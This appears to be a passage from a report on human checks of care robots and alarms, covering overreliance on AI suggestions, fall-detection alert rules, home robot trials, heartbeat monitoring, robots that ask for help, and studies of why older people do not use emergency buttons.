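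The dislike came mainly from people who enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition. They trusted the forcing designs significantly less and liked them less, even though the designs cut the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 77% to 57%. People who enjoy mental effort less did not mind the designs, and the share of wrong suggestions they followed fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant drop. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing designs could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence is mixed. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly at the harder task of finding the best replacement.

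Forcing people to think does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This may be because people cannot see whether a patient will become violent, whereas a photograph of a meal shows much of what they need to know. Counting tablets is more like judging the meal, so asking the son for his own count before showing him the robot's has a reasonable chance of working.

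A designer also has to decide what happens if the son doesn't answer. A website can withhold its suggestion until the user has made a choice, but if the tablet robot stopped work until the son had entered his count, his mother would miss her medicine because he was busy. It would be safer for the robot to keep delivering and pass the overdue check to someone else.

### Making the check easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues start from the idea that relying on a machine is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, and often decide without much thought that checking is not worth it. If that is right, making checks easier should lead people to check more, even if their trust stays the same.

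In one experiment, 340 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted route made no difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions. It made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes either. In the largest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people with the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and gave more correct answers overall. Forcing people to think produced no such overall gain in the meal experiment, but the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

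Another 170 people received the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlighted route but took more work to follow, and people who received it relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who received no explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*, across all five studies, with 731 people in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. The same paper cites another experiment in which showing part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, and showing the complete solution reduced it more.

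The life-support simulation gives some support for this in a setting where the operator has more at stake. Students checked diagnoses of simple faults almost completely, because this took only a few clicks. For the most complex faults, they also had to adjust the controls and watch what happened, and they skipped that part more often. Students with the fully automatic aid skipped it most often.

These results favour a photograph of the cup over a written log of the robot's movements. If the photograph arrives on the son's phone, he can check a delivery in 15 seconds instead of the ten minutes that a visit or a count takes. By the interval formula, a check that quick would be worth making at every dose. His mother has poor eyesight and needs a different check. For example, she could shake a metal cup and hear whether there was a tablet inside.

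Easier checking works only if people can see the failure in what they check. The researchers ensured this in the mazes by drawing every wrong route through a wall. But a robot could send yesterday's photograph by mistake, and the son would see a tablet in a cup that is now empty. Including the kitchen clock in the picture would help him notice.

The son might also get bored and start swiping the photographs away without looking at them, because he would see an empty cup only once or twice a year. In the maze experiment, by contrast, one in five of the AI's suggestions was wrong, so people who checked soon found mistakes. The agency could plant a picture of an empty cup once a month and correct it within minutes if the son did not react. This would not affect the tablets or disturb his mother, and would take him only a moment each time.

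### From the laboratory to a household

The longest run of correct diagnoses in the Berlin experiments was 20, but with the tablet robot, the effect of one planted fault would have to last through hundreds of uneventful deliveries unless somebody repeated the fault. How often it would need repeating is an open question. Researchers could answer it by planting faults at different intervals in different households and counting how many each family noticed.

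The benefit of exposing people to failures also depends on telling them which ones they missed. In Berlin, the experimenter told students after each training unit how well they had detected the faults. At home, a family may never discover a missed tablet, and will then believe the week went well. Anyone who plants faults in a household has to tell the family which ones it overlooked, preferably the same day.

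Participants in these experiments had also agreed to follow a procedure and were paid for it, whereas nobody can require the son to count tablets. A care home can make a daily check part of a nurse's duties and allow time for it on the rota. Required checks are therefore likely to work better where staff supervise the robot than in private homes, where a family under strain will drop whatever takes longest. A check that takes a few seconds is more promising for such families.

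## Technical tests of robots that call for help

A family with no time for even a quick check depends on the robot to raise the alarm. The robot must then decide when to call someone, based on uncertain signs such as a person lying still. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog whose rules for this decision are simple enough to work through by hand.

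### From a fall to an alert

The system uses a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with a separate webcam, speaker and laptop. In companion mode, the robot behaves normally while the software monitors video and sound for signs of trouble. In danger-awareness mode, it stops, raises its body slightly, shows a yellow light and asks, "Are you okay?" In emergency mode, it shows a red light and sounds an alarm. It also sends alerts over the home network, and by email and text message if the household has set this up. The user can end danger-awareness mode by saying "okay" or pressing a button, or start emergency mode immediately by saying "help" or pressing another button.

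The software looks for four signs and adds up their weights.

| Sign | Weight | What the software looks for | How long it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.55 | A sharp drop of the body within 1.2 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Distress speech | 0.50 | A phrase such as "I fell" or "I cannot get up" | 10 seconds |
| Lying | 0.35 | A lying posture for five seconds | While it lasts |
| Closed eyes | 0.25 | Eyes shut for five seconds | While it lasts |

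The total, capped at 1, determines how long the robot waits for an answer before it enters emergency mode. It waits 60 seconds if the total is at least 0.50, 40 seconds if it is at least 0.70 and 20 seconds if it is at least 0.90. Lying down or having closed eyes scores below 0.50 on its own, but a separate rule starts a 60-second wait for either.

When a new sign appears, the software adds the waiting time for the new total to the current time. It then keeps whichever deadline is earlier, the old one or the new one, so new evidence can shorten the wait but never extend it. Suppose a woman falls, closes her eyes and is then recognisably lying down:

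| Seconds after the fall | New sign | Total | Newly calculated deadline | Deadline kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fall | 0.55 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 60 |
| 10 | Closed eyes | 0.80 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 50 |
| 25 | Lying | 1.00 | 25 + 20 = 45 | 45 |

If she says nothing, the robot enters emergency mode 45 seconds after the fall. But if the software recognised the lying posture only after 35 seconds, the fall would no longer count, the total would be 0.60 and the deadline would stay at 50 seconds. If someone slides slowly to the floor, the software may never register a fall, and the robot would then wait the full 60 seconds.

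Three of the four signs come from the same camera, so they are not independent. A chair in front of the lens could hide all three, and closed eyes are not visible if a person is lying with her face turned away. Meng and colleagues chose the weights by hand and say that the total is not a probability of an emergency, so a total of 0.80 does not mean that four out of five such cases are real.

### What the robot-dog trials tested

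Meng and colleagues first ran 105 automated trials, feeding invented signs directly into the software. They ran each of 21 set-ups five times, and every trial gave the result the rules required. For example, when the software received a sign of lying down about three seconds after a sign of a fall, it moved the deadline from 60 seconds to 23.

In another 25 trials, one researcher acted out five situations in front of the camera, five times each. A fall, closed eyes or lying down, each on its own, triggered emergency mode after 60 seconds. A fall followed by closed eyes triggered it after an average of 45.8 seconds, and a fall followed by lying down after 26.9.

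These trials show that the rules run as written, but not how many real falls the system would detect or how many false alarms it would raise in a home. The camera stood 1.2 metres in front of a researcher who knew what the system was meant to detect, and nobody measured whether an alert reached a phone. The researchers demonstrated the spoken commands separately on video, not in the logged trials.

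Sleep can easily cause false alarms. If a user dozes off in front of the camera, the robot will ask whether she is okay once her eyes have been closed for more than five seconds. If she sleeps through the question, it will raise an emergency a minute later. Someone who naps every afternoon could set off a false alarm every day. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the robot ask again before raising the alarm, or take into account the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa.

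Shortening the wait also brings a modest benefit. In the staged trials, lying down after a fall triggered the alarm about 33 seconds sooner. That could matter to someone whose heart has stopped, but a neighbour who takes two hours to arrive would get there only half a minute sooner. The shorter wait also gives someone unhurt by a fall less time to cancel the alarm.

### Care robots in people's homes

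Earlier robots had combined companionship with fall detection. The European project CompanionAble gave its robot Hector fall detection, emergency calls and remote monitoring, and in 2013 researchers described an evaluation with users who had mild cognitive impairments. Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm, spent three weeks in each of 18 homes in Austria, Greece and Sweden in 2015. It could make an emergency call if it detected someone falling, lying on the floor or gesturing for help.

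Bajones (2023), in *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*, counted 555 emergency calls raised by the robots, about two for every day of use, and 94 raised by users. No real emergency occurred in any of the homes. Many of the robots' calls came from mistakes in fall detection or from the fitness programme, when the software mistook exercise movements for a call for help.

The emergency function was also often partly or completely out of order. Bajones's figures show that it worked fully on 155 of the 268 days when the robots were in use (58%), partly on 82 and not at all on 31. The robots were switched off on another 75 days, so the households had a fully working emergency function on only 45% of days after the introductory period.

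This did not make people feel too safe. All the participants said that Hobbit had not made them feel safer at home, and one said she could not reach its emergency button if she were lying on the floor. In *Social service robots to support independent living*, Pripfl, Körtner and colleagues (2016) found the same in seven households and suggested that the robot's slowness and lack of robustness, and the users' good health, might explain it. These findings don't show whether relatives visited or phoned less often while the robot was there.

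A later home trial produced far fewer false alarms. In *Enhancing Home Safety through Multisensory Robotic Detection of Fallen Persons*, Feilacher, Jakl and colleagues (2025) fitted a commercial robot vacuum cleaner with a voice assistant and a connection to an emergency service. The robot takes pictures as it cleans and makes shorter trips just to search for someone on the floor. This can help people who have an alarm pendant but don't press it. Software scores each picture for whether it shows a person lying down. If one score exceeds 0.91, or two of the last 14 exceed 0.85, the robot stops and asks whether the person needs help. If it fails twice to get a clear answer, it asks again more sternly, and after two more failures it notifies the emergency service and sends a picture.

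Six people aged 60 to 80 each had the robot for a month. In 184 days and 208 runs, it raised one false alarm. While the participant was out, the software mistook a pile of clothes for a person, and the robot raised the alarm when it got no answer. One false alarm in 184 days is about two a year, although the true rate could be as high as nine.

The robot raises few false alarms, but it makes only about one run a day, so most of the time it isn't checking for falls. If the runs were evenly spaced, someone who fell at a random moment would wait nearly 11 hours on average for the next one. Feilacher and colleagues say the robot is not designed for an immediate response and recommend it as a backup to a faster detector.

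The participants rated their trust in the robot's ability to detect a person lying down at 4.8 out of 5. They had seen it find them when they lay down on purpose, but the researchers report no real falls. The rating is therefore weak evidence that the robot can be trusted to detect someone who has fallen behind a bed.

### A smartwatch, a robot and a question

A wearable sensor can start a robot's search as soon as someone falls. *A ROS-Based Multi-Modal Architecture for Fall Detection and Response* (Zoughalian, Tarakli and colleagues, 2026) describes a smartwatch that detects a sharp impact followed by a second of little movement, then summons a humanoid robot. The robot visits four places in turn until its camera finds a fallen person. It asks whether the person is all right and classifies them as responsive or unresponsive.

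Eight adults aged 24 to 31 tested the system in a laboratory arranged like a flat. Each fell forwards and backwards onto a mat, knelt to pick something up and lay down on a couch. The system succeeded in 29 of the 32 trials (90.6%). The reported rates imply that the watch detected 15 of the 16 falls and also flagged three harmless movements, one of which the camera then ruled out.

In this arrangement, the robot starts looking for the person only after the watch summons it. Its camera can therefore cancel a false alarm from the watch but can't detect a fall the watch misses, including one that happens when the person has taken the watch off to shower. A robot that also made its own search runs would detect some of those falls.

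The robot took an average of 27 seconds to find the person and 16.5 seconds to assess them, or 43.5 seconds in total. It would probably take longer in a real home with more rooms and closed doors. Zoughalian and colleagues had not yet connected the robot to a caregiver, so it only recorded the result, and the total does not include the time help would take to arrive.

### Laboratory accuracy and real falls

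*A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* lists sensitivities (the share of falls detected) for fall detectors that are mostly above 90%, but most were measured in controlled or simulated tests. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2025), in *Fall Detection in Elderly People*, found that systems performed best with room sensors, either alone or combined with wearable ones. The kind of sensor may matter less than the test setting. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, found that simulated tests consistently gave better results than tests in dementia care. Some detectors scored 100% with healthy people who fell on purpose.

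Fall-detection results can change even between laboratories. Before their main test, Zoughalian and colleagues tried two sets of watch settings from earlier papers on five people. One set detected 64% of the staged falls and the other 25%. Their own settings, adjusted in pilot tests, detected 90%.

People who fall on purpose also tend to fall in ways a detector can recognise. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* describes a test in which a camera and floor sensors detected 72 of 80 staged falls. Several slow collapses had only a weak impact, which may have made them harder to detect. Feilacher and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,417 falls among older people, many of whom fell while getting out of bed, standing up, sitting or using a wheelchair. Such falls often lack the clear impact that many detectors rely on.

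The clearest evidence about real falls comes from a care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* reports that a camera system detected 39 of 74 falls (53%), while staff reported 21 (28%) through the facility's usual process. Only 45% of the system's alerts were correct, which implies about 47 false alerts in 267 observation days.

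After an update partway through the study, the share of falls detected rose from 40% to 68%, but false alerts also became more frequent, going from about one every eight days to one every four or five. The two periods involved different falls, many from the same people, so the update may not explain the whole change.

| System | Where | Falls caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and floor sensors | Laboratory | 72 of 80, staged | 2 |
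| Smartwatch, then robot | Laboratory | 15 of 16, staged | 2 in 16 harmless movements |
| Camera system | Care facility | 39 of 74, real | About 47 in 267 days |
| Wearable sensors and beacons | Homes | 92%, real | 0.65 a day |
| Hobbit | Homes | No emergency occurred | About 2 a day |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Homes | No real fall reported | 1 in 184 days |

The wearable system in the table comes from a study of people with multiple sclerosis, summarised in *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*. It correctly dismissed 98% of harmless events but still raised 0.65 false alarms a day, or about 237 a year. The recordings contained only 270 seconds of falls, so the 92% figure for detecting falls is based on very little data.

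A buyer would learn more from the number of false alarms per day than from a percentage. In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting that number, how long a system takes to recover from a fault, and how much work it creates for staff.

### When the robot itself fails

An alert that depends on the robot fails when the robot loses power, crashes or loses its network connection. The Hobbit team concluded that the robot should always keep at least 30% of its battery charge so that it could find the user and handle an entire emergency. Vincze, Bajones and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* that the robot's measurement of its remaining charge was unreliable and that users could not easily tell how much was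 left. In the one case where the software recorded the charge as the robot went to recharge by itself, the charge was 9%.

*Log Data Analysis of Long-Term Household Trials*, by Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, reports that a software bug also sometimes stopped Hobbit's data recording without notifying the developers. By the time they found out, they had lost data from 119 of 371 days, and they could recover it for only 36 of those 119. The 555 emergency calls are therefore probably an undercount. An auditor who relied on the recording alone might have mistaken a gap in the data for a period with few or no calls.

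Good design limits how much a single failure disables. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that a robot keep its basic local functions running when the network fails and show clearly which services are unavailable. The robot dog follows part of this advice. Its laptop processes pictures and speech without the internet, and a failed text message does not stop the local alarm. But the software only records the failed message in its log, which does not help a woman who has fallen. If the laptop crashes, the whole system stops working.

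The solution is for the robot to send a short message, known as a heartbeat, every few minutes to a separate device with its own battery and mobile connection. If the messages stop, the device contacts the son, and then the care agency if he does not respond. A flat battery, a crash and a broken network card all stop the messages, so the device can raise the alert without identifying the fault.

A heartbeat can greatly shorten the time a dead alarm goes unnoticed. The pendants in the earlier example failed after 1,000 days on average, and testing them every 30 days left them dead 1.5% of the time. If a heartbeat revealed the failure within half an hour and a replacement took two days to arrive, they would be dead 0.2% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the two-day wait, when somebody would need to phone or visit.

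The device has to allow for lost messages. Suppose the robot sends a heartbeat every five minutes and one in 1,000 gets lost. If the device alerted the son after every missing message, he would get about two false alarms a week. If losses were independent, three in a row would almost never happen. But a router that takes 15 minutes to restart can block three in a row, so waiting half an hour before sending an alert would be more practical. A missing heartbeat usually means a technical fault, so the first response should be a phone call to the mother rather than an ambulance.

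A fall detector should send its heartbeat only after the camera has delivered a fresh picture and the software has processed it. Hobbit could drive while its recording was not working, so a heartbeat from the computer that controlled its wheels would have kept arriving. Feilacher and colleagues' robot constantly checks the connections between its parts and tries again when a message is not acknowledged. However, the computer that supervises these checks draws its power from the robot, so a separate device would still be needed to detect a flat battery. That device can also fail, so it should send its own heartbeat to a staffed call centre.

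### Robots that ask when they are unsure

A robot can also call a human before anything goes wrong, when it can't tell what to do. If the mother asks for her tablets and there are two boxes on the counter, asking which one to bring takes a few seconds, while bringing the wrong one could harm her. It is hard to decide how unsure the robot must be before it asks.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called KnowNo. A language model generates several possible next actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot removes the actions that score below a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

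The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. Suppose an agency has 99 past situations in which it knows the right action, and it wants the right action to be among the options kept at least 90% of the time. It lists the confidence the model gave to the right action in each situation and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest value. If a new situation is of the same kind as the old ones, the confidence in its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a 10% chance.

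If the threshold is 0.12 and the model gives the white box 0.55, the blue box 0.38 and everything else less than 0.12, two actions remain and the robot asks for help. If the model gives the white box 0.93, the robot brings it. The scores don't have to be true probabilities, because the threshold is based on how low correct actions scored in past cases. Ren and colleagues extended the method to tasks with several steps, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

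The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble past ones, the person answers correctly, and the robot then carries out the action without a mistake. New situations may stop resembling past ones after a move, a new prescription or a software update. The 90% is also an average, so a robot could meet it while being right 99% of the time with familiar boxes and far less often with new ones.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks. A robot with a poor model can meet any target by asking almost every time. Ren and colleagues reported that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with, but stricter targets require more questions. To limit wrong choices to one in 500, the agency would need at least 499 past cases, and with exactly that many, the most confusing case alone would set the threshold. If the robot then asked for help with 5% of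 its 730 deliveries a year, someone would have to answer about 36 questions a year. The mother may not be able to answer them if she has dementia, so the robot also needs a second person to ask and must be able to wait safely.

Later work applies the same statistics to robots already carrying out a task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues use recordings of successful runs to set how unusual a robot's behaviour can become before triggering an alarm. *SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, checks the internal signals of the model controlling the robot for signs of failure, including on tasks that were not in the detector's training data.

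Calibrating a failure detector on successful runs limits its false alarm rate, but not the share of failures it misses. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a tablet robot could stop unnecessarily about 36 times a year while failing only once or twice.

Designers could use the same approach for the robot dog instead of choosing thresholds by hand. They could record ordinary days, including naps, to see how high the total climbs when nothing is wrong, and then set a limit on false alarms for that household.

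Having the robot ask what to do next would not have helped with the jammed outlet. The robot had the right box and cup, so it had only one possible action and no reason to ask. A son whose robot asks sensible questions about unfamiliar boxes might even take its silence on other days to mean that the tablet had arrived.

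## Field studies and interviews on alarms and check-in calls at home

Older people wore personal alarms long before robots could call for help. The alarm is usually a pendant or wristband with a button that connects the wearer to a call centre, where staff ask what is wrong and send a neighbour, a relative or an ambulance. Care homes and sheltered housing (flats with a warden on call) also have bells and pull cords. All of these depend on somebody pressing or pulling them, and people who have fallen often do not.

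### Falls with an alarm in the home

Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, 265 times in all. In 143 of these falls, the person was alone and could not get up. They had some kind of alarm in 141 of those falls but did not use it in 113 (80%).

| Where the person fell | Falls alone, unable to get up, with an alarm | Alarm not used | On the floor for an hour or more |
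|---|---|---|---|
| Own home | 36 | 28 (78%) | 14 (39%) |
| Sheltered housing | 39 | 23 (59%) | 17 (44%) |
| Care home or hospital | 66 | 62 (94%) | 7 (11%) |

People who used their alarm after a fall usually got help quickly. Outside care homes and hospitals, they used it after 24 falls. They were on the floor for less than an hour in 23 of these, and the time is unknown for the other. In at least 31 of the 51 falls where the alarm was not used, the person was on the floor for an hour or more. This difference cannot all be attributed to the alarm, because people alert enough to press a button may also be better at attracting help in other ways. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long wait on the floor, after adjustment for age, sex and mobility.

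Care-home residents who fell hardly ever rang for help, but few of them lay on the floor for long, probably because staff came past and found them. A staff round is a check-in that works even if the resident can't reach a bell, forgets she has one or doesn't want to use it. For this reason, Fleming and Brayne suggest checking on residents with dementia more often.

According to *The Biomechanics of Healthy Older Adults Rising from the Floor Independently*, people who lie on the floor for over an hour after a fall are more likely to die within six months, even if the fall did not injure them.

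These figures matter to families who check less often once they have an alarm. Suppose a daughter phones her mother every evening and would therefore learn of a serious fall after 12 hours on average. She then buys her mother a pendant and stops phoning, so the next person to notice a fall would be a cleaner who comes once a week. If the mother presses the button after 32% of falls, as people living outside care homes in Cambridge did, and otherwise waits to be found, her average wait rises from 12 hours to 57. If the daughter buys the pendant and keeps phoning, the wait drops to about eight hours.

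A mediocre automatic detector also compares better when people rarely press their alarms. The camera system described earlier caught 53% of real falls in a care facility, while care-home residents in the Cambridge study rang for help after only 6% of theirs. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different illnesses and the camera also sent many false alerts.

### Why people leave the button alone

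Fleming and Brayne recorded what people and their relatives told them about each fall. One woman had put her pendant on the bedside table while undressing, lost her balance and could not reach it. She lay on the floor all night, until someone delivering a newspaper heard her through the doorbell intercom. Another kept hers on the back of a chair because she did not "have to wear it yet". A third was wearing hers but feared that pressing it would mean going to hospital, so she shuffled from the bathroom to an armchair. A confused woman wrongly thought she had set off the alarm.

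An automatic detector would help the woman whose pendant was out of reach and the one who only thought she had pressed it, but it might not help the woman who was afraid of hospital. The robot dog takes no further action if its user says "okay", and someone determined to manage alone may well say that while still on the floor. A robot that can see the user is still lying there could ask again ten minutes later and offer to fetch a neighbour instead of an ambulance.

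Her fear was partly justified, since 12 of the 20 people in the study who lay on the floor for an hour or more went into hospital because of a fall during the year. But many callers only need help getting up. *The Biomechanics of Healthy Older Adults Rising from the Floor Independently* cites a review in which 11% to 56% of older people who called an ambulance after a fall did not need to go to hospital. Families could tell a new owner this when they give them the pendant.

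A smaller German study found the same reluctance among younger owners. For *Satisfaction and use of personal emergency response systems*, Heinbüchner, Hautzinger and colleagues (2010) interviewed 52 customers of an alarm provider in Stuttgart, whose average age was 81. Fourteen never wore the button when alone at home, and only seven wore it day and night. Thirteen had recently fallen while alone and spent more than five minutes on the floor. Eleven of these did not press the button, mostly because they wanted to manage by themselves.

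The true share of owners who never wear the button is probably higher. Heinbüchner and colleagues telephoned 265 customers, of whom 213 declined to take part, and a quarter of those who declined said they had no experience of the alarm or did not use it.

The same customers rated their satisfaction with their alarms at 90 on average, on a scale from 1 to 100, but satisfied customers wore the button no more than dissatisfied ones. Customers who thought the alarm was important did wear it more, but of the 12 who never wore it and rated its importance, nine rated it above the middle of the scale. A provider that surveyed only satisfaction would have concluded that its service worked well. An auditor who asked to see the button would have found that some customers kept it in a drawer.

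Wearing rates can be much higher than this. *New Freedom through Medical Devices* surveyed 620 users of a Swiss wristwatch with an emergency button. Among those who answered, 98% said they wore it during the day and 93% at night. Fifty-five had used it to call for help, most often after a fall at home. A watch is useful every day and attracts less attention than a pendant, which may explain part of the difference. However, people who return questionnaires about a device are likely to be its more enthusiastic users. The survey counted only emergencies in which people called for help, so it does not show how often people fell and did not call.

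In that survey, 23 of the 55 people had worn the watch for more than a year before they needed it. During such a long quiet period, wearers should test the alarm themselves. A monthly test call then also shows whether they can find the button and know what happens next.

### False alarms and the people who answer

Alarm fatigue means that people who have heard many false alarms respond to the next one late or not at all. It can affect a son who gets alerts on his phone at work as much as a nurse on a ward. Automatic fall detectors at home can easily cause it, because real falls are so rare that most alarms are false.

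False alarms also burden the people an alarm is meant to protect. A daughter told Fleming and Brayne that her mother refused a pendant because it might keep going off by mistake. The mother already worried about the pull cords in her sheltered flat, and often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off in case she pulled the wrong cord and set off the alarm, which made a fall more likely.

Heinbüchner and colleagues cite earlier research in which owners used their alarms more if they had received a positive response to previous calls, had fallen before, had received instruction or had bought the system themselves. How the call centre treats a mistaken call may therefore affect whether the person presses the button next time. This does not prove that a friendly answer causes more use, but giving one takes little effort. Fining or scolding people for false alarms would be a poor way to save staff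 time.

Detecting a fall within 20 seconds helps little if the neighbour who answers the robot's alert can't get through a locked door. *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation*, a review of 33 studies, lists being unable to let helpers in among the reasons people give for not using the alarm, along with forgetting to wear it and being unable to press it. Escalation plans have to include a key, a key safe or a lock that someone can open from outside, and a rehearsal would reveal a missing key before an emergency.

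### Check-ins by button, telephone and robot

A person presses a pendant to call for help, but with a check-in she signals that she is well, and help is sent if she doesn't. Like a robot's heartbeat signal, a check-in needs no action from someone who has collapsed, and it also reveals a flat battery.

A daily check-in button causes a false alarm whenever the user forgets to press it. *Tablet-Based Well-Being Check for the Elderly* describes an Australian study in which Swinburne University of Technology researchers interviewed 12 people about an alarm system with such a button. The provider rang users each time they forgot to press it, and they disliked these calls. They also felt that pressing the button had no social meaning and complained that the system didn't notify their families. A button that sent a relative a message they could answer would serve the same purpose and give the user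 a reason to press it.

A daily button is also slow to reveal a fall. If a woman presses it at nine every morning and falls at ten, nobody will notice a missed press for 23 hours. Over many falls, the average delay is 12 hours. Adding an evening press halves the average delay, but she then has two presses a day to remember.

Newer services carry on a conversation. In South Korea, the technology company Naver's CareCall uses a language model to phone people who live alone, and staff follow up worrying calls. Hyodol, a talking doll for older people there, reports to social workers. Medication-dispensing robots release tablets at set times and alert a nurse or relative if nobody takes them. All three can save staff time, but they check different things, and some cannot check the tablet robot from the opening example.

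| Check-in | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Independent check on a tablet robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily button | The user can still press it | A fall just after the press, a missed tablet | No check on the tablets |
| AI telephone call | The user answers, and what she reports | A dose she wrongly remembers taking | Yes, if the caller does not rely on the robot's log |
| Companion robot's report | Movement, speech and answers | Faults in its own sensors | Yes, if it is a separate machine and somebody or something observes the tablets |
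| Dispenser's missed-dose alert | Nobody removed the tablets | An empty packet, a tablet in the bin | No, because the dispenser produces the record |

The dispenser's alert checks on the patient, so it cannot reveal that the machine has recorded an empty packet as a full one. Another gap is that some people with dementia need somebody standing beside them to say "take your pill now", and others do not understand what the tablet is and throw it away, as a professional carer explained in Wangmo, Tian and colleagues' *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025). A nurse would catch much of what the alert misses by counting leftover tablets, occasionally looking in the bin and comparing refills with the pharmacy's record.

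An AI telephone call depends less on the dispenser, but the AI can itself fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a town phones 100 people a day. Staff would need more than eight hours to make the calls themselves at five minutes each. If an AI makes the calls and staff spend ten minutes on each of the ten that go unanswered or sound worrying, staff need an hour and 40 minutes. But no human has heard the other 90 people, and if the software mistakes slurred speech for a bad line, nobody will follow it up.

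Staff could spend part of the saved time listening to a random sample of calls that the software passed as normal. If they heard 20 a week and found nothing wrong for 15 weeks, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 1% on the share of missed problems among such calls. That is a useful audit, but a 1% miss rate would still mean close to one missed problem a day in this town. The sample would also have to include people with strong accents or poor hearing, for whom the software may do worse than average.

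A missed appointment with a robot is a weak sign of trouble. *Co-STAR* (2026) tested a robot that led people with dementia through mental exercises in their homes. Over 63 days, participants completed 31 sessions and missed 37. The reasons included unavailable carers, technical difficulties and loss of interest. If the robot had alerted a nurse after every missed session, it would have sent 37 alerts, many of them for reasons like these. The robot could instead ask the family for a reason first and alert the nurse only if nobody replied.

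### Whom an exoskeleton should alert

Carers may also disagree about who should receive an alert. In *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018) surveyed 97 parents of children with a movement disability about robotic exoskeletons, which are wearable powered frames that help a child walk. At the time, the devices gave only limited help with slow walking under controlled conditions. Yet 62% of the parents would typically or completely trust their child to handle a risky situation in one, such as climbing stairs.

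The question was about trust in the child, so some of these parents may simply have a careful child. It is more worrying that 59 expected their child to try to run in the exoskeleton, 27 to climb and 16 to jump.

If the child got into a risky situation, 48% of responding parents wanted the device to alert them first, and 41% wanted it to warn the child first. The choice depends on the purpose of the alert. Nearly half preferred to receive their own alerts by text message, but a text to a parent at work cannot stop a fall on the stairs that takes a second, while a warning to the child might. The parent still needs to know once the child has fallen, and an exoskeleton could easily send both messages.

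Clinicians tend to be warier than parents. Of 78 who answered similar questions, 57% were somewhat or very concerned that a child would not use the device safely outside the clinic, and 72% would alert the parent first. More than a third wanted the device to stop working in a risky situation, compared with 14% of parents. Borenstein and colleagues point out that stopping while a child is climbing could cause serious harm. An automatic stop is better suited to the moment before a child starts up the stairs than to when the child is halfway up.

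Parents whose child had already used an exoskeleton trusted their child more than other parents trusted theirs (3.8 compared with 2.8 on a five-point scale). They may have learned that their child was sensible, or supervised sessions without a fall may have made them too confident, as weeks without incident did with the feeding robot. A single survey cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Parents who trusted such devices from the start may also have been more willing to let their child try one.

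There are other reasons to treat the parents' survey with some caution. Borenstein and colleagues recruited respondents through Facebook within two days, collected answers anonymously, and could not rule out that some people answered more than once. Three quarters said their child had used an exoskeleton, a surprisingly high share for such expensive equipment. The researchers also warn that parents may not act as they expect to.

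### Carers who want to know, but not every time

The main difficulty for carers of people with dementia is deciding which events deserve an alert. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reports interviews with 14 family carers and professionals about a robot that would notice when a person had lost track of the time or place. Twelve were generally open to the idea. Ten wanted the robot to involve a carer in some cases, particularly when there was a safety risk or the robot was unsure.

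They did not want a message about every moment of confusion. Confusion can return many times a day, and carers sometimes leave it uncorrected on purpose because correction makes the person angry or distressed. Seven participants said that a carer's tolerance for a system strongly influences whether people adopt it and keep using it. Akinrintoyo and Salomons conclude that the robot must not add to the carer's work.

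The two wishes conflict at night. Eight participants described disorientation at night as a particular problem, because there are few staff and relatives are absent. One family carer said she would want a phone call, since a call suggests urgency. A mental health practitioner thought it would be much better for the robot to get the person back to bed without disturbing the carer.

A robot could satisfy both by handling the event in stages. If a man gets up at three in the morning, the robot tells him that it is still night and waits. If he goes back to bed, it leaves a note for the carer to read in the morning. If he heads for the front door, a door sensor calls the carer directly, so the call does not depend on the robot judging his intentions correctly. The morning notes let the carer know about repeated wandering that never triggers a call, which could be a reason to fit a better lock.

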